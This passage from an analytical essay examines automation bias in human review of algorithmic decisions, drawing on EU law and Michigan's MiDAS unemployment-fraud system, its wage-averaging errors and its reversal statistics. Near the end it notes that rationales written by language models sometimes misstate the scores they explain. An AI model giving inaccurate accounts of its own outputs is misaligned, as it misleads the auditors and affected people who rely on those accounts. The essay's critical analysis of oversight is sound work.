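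Proving that a score caused a particular mistake is harder still. Suppose that analysts wrongly decline 12 of every 100 honest orders of a certain kind when they see no score, and 30 of every 100 when they see a misleadingly high one. The score has then caused about 18 of the 30 mistakes, but a court usually has to judge an individual case, and nothing in the file shows whether that customer was one of the 18.

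Laux and Ruschemeier think that repeating the decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, for example to see whether a reviewer spent only seconds on each case. They also note that proving bias requires knowing the right answer, which people may dispute when the issue is fairness. Both problems are somewhat easier to solve for fraud, because a bank that regularly plants test cases with known answers already has the repeated measurements an expert would want.

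The Act mentions no other bias, so providers may be tempted to make reviewers too sceptical. In a benefit office, rejecting correct advice could stop an honest person's payments just as easily as accepting wrong advice.

Complying with Article 14 does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier read the SCHUFA ruling to mean that whether a decision counts as automated depends on how much the automated result determines it. On that reading, an agency could train its staff about automation bias and still be making automated decisions if staff nearly always follow the score.

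### How Michigan's software accused people

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and impose penalties. The magazine Government Technology reports that the system also searched old claims, some from as early as 2007. The local newspaper Northern Express reports that one woman received a bill for almost $9,000 and was later cleared.

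Many people had little chance to object. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

One common mistake came from averaging wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The $7,800 total averages $600 a week, so the person seems to have hidden $600 of earnings in every week of the claim.

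The agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed against, according to the final figures it published in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

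In total, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings and was refunding more than $20.8 million. These percentages are the share of accusations that the agency withdrew, not false alarm rates, which would measure the share of honest claimants it accused.

The official error rate of 85% is the best figure for all 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone. News reports often give 93%, as in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), but that figure comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), on a trade union website, reports errors in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that review. If all 22,427 were among the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest.

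The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received more money than they were entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had often treated an overpayment as evidence of dishonesty.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

The error rate was 85% without investigators and 44% with them, but the investigators may not have caused the difference, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. The computer started every case and referred some to an investigator, and the accusations it referred may already have been stronger or weaker than the others.

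The figures also leave out every accusation that an investigator dismissed, because the agency reviewed only cases that ended in a penalty. This makes the investigators' contribution impossible to calculate. For every 100 fraud findings they let stand, 56 survived the review and 44 did not. Two assumptions give very different results:

- If 44% of the accusations sent to them were wrong, they may have dismissed none of the wrong ones.
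- If 85% were wrong, and they upheld every correct one, the 56 correct accusations would have arrived with about 317 wrong ones. Only 44 of those remained, so the investigators would have dismissed about 86% of them.

The published figures fit either assumption, but they show that an investigator's involvement did not make a fraud finding reliable. About 9,900 fraud findings involving an investigator failed the later review.

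The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains why the fraud findings that involved staff failed. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these findings and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
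| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body had returned the case | 0.5% |

Automation bias may have contributed, but the table is not good evidence of it. Averaging wages was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so investigators who accepted a wage the computer had averaged may have been following office rules that did not let them correct it.

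Some of the accused may also have been guilty. When an employer did not supply weekly wages, the agency reversed the finding because it could no longer prove fraud. The agency that had made the accusations also carried out the review, which excluded the 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal.

The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and since then only trained staff have decided fraud cases. A legal settlement announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) made the reforms binding. Having staff decide is not enough by itself, because many findings that involved staff later failed. The ban on averaging wages probably mattered at least as much for those cases, because it removed the most common cause of error.

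### Three uses of an explanation

Reviewers, accused people and auditors need an explanation for different purposes, so an explanation can fail one of them and still help another.

| | Question | What they need | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Is this recommendation wrong? | Evidence they can check quickly | More corrective overrides, without an equal rise in detrimental ones |
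| Accused person | Why did this happen, and what can I dispute? | The facts used and the reason, in time to appeal | The person can point out an error and have it corrected |
| Auditor | What did the system and the reviewer do, in this case and others? | The original data, the version of the model, the cut-offs and the reviewer's actions | The auditor can reproduce the result and find repeated errors |

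The experiments with reviewers found little evidence that the usual explanations help them catch a system's mistakes, and in most of these experiments the explanation added no new facts about the case. The accused person can often supply such facts. An investigator might find "We divided your $7,800 by 13 weeks" reasonable, but the claimant would know at once that it was wrong and which payslips would prove it.

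Michigan's figures support this. The agency made 15% of the reversals in its interim report after claimants gave it new information. It also said that appeal hearings often bring out new facts. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions of all kinds. These figures show that the accused can supply evidence that a reviewer could not get from any explanation. They do not prove that better explanations lead to more successful challenges, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

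For that to happen, the explanation has to arrive in time, and the person who hears the objection must be free to act on it. Even a perfect explanation of how wages were averaged would not have helped a claimant who never received it, and it would have helped little if the official hearing the appeal had to follow the same rule.

An auditor needs much more detail than an accused person does. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a court-appointed expert wanted the woman's data, the formula, the value the company had given each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these, an auditor could recalculate her score and check whether the company had treated similar people alike.

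The CJEU did not make this list the standard for explanations to individuals, most of whom could do little with it. A single sentence about what would have changed the result would be of little use to an auditor, and it might be false. The woman had received information that suggested her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her a poor risk. She could not have found the reason without access to the company's records.

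Rationales written by a language model cannot replace those records, because the models sometimes misstate the scores they explain. An auditor also needs to know what was on the reviewer's screen, how long the reviewer spent on the case and whether they gave their own answer before seeing the system's. With records from thousands of cases, an auditor can find a mistake such as the averaged wages even if every reviewer who saw it thought it was reasonable.
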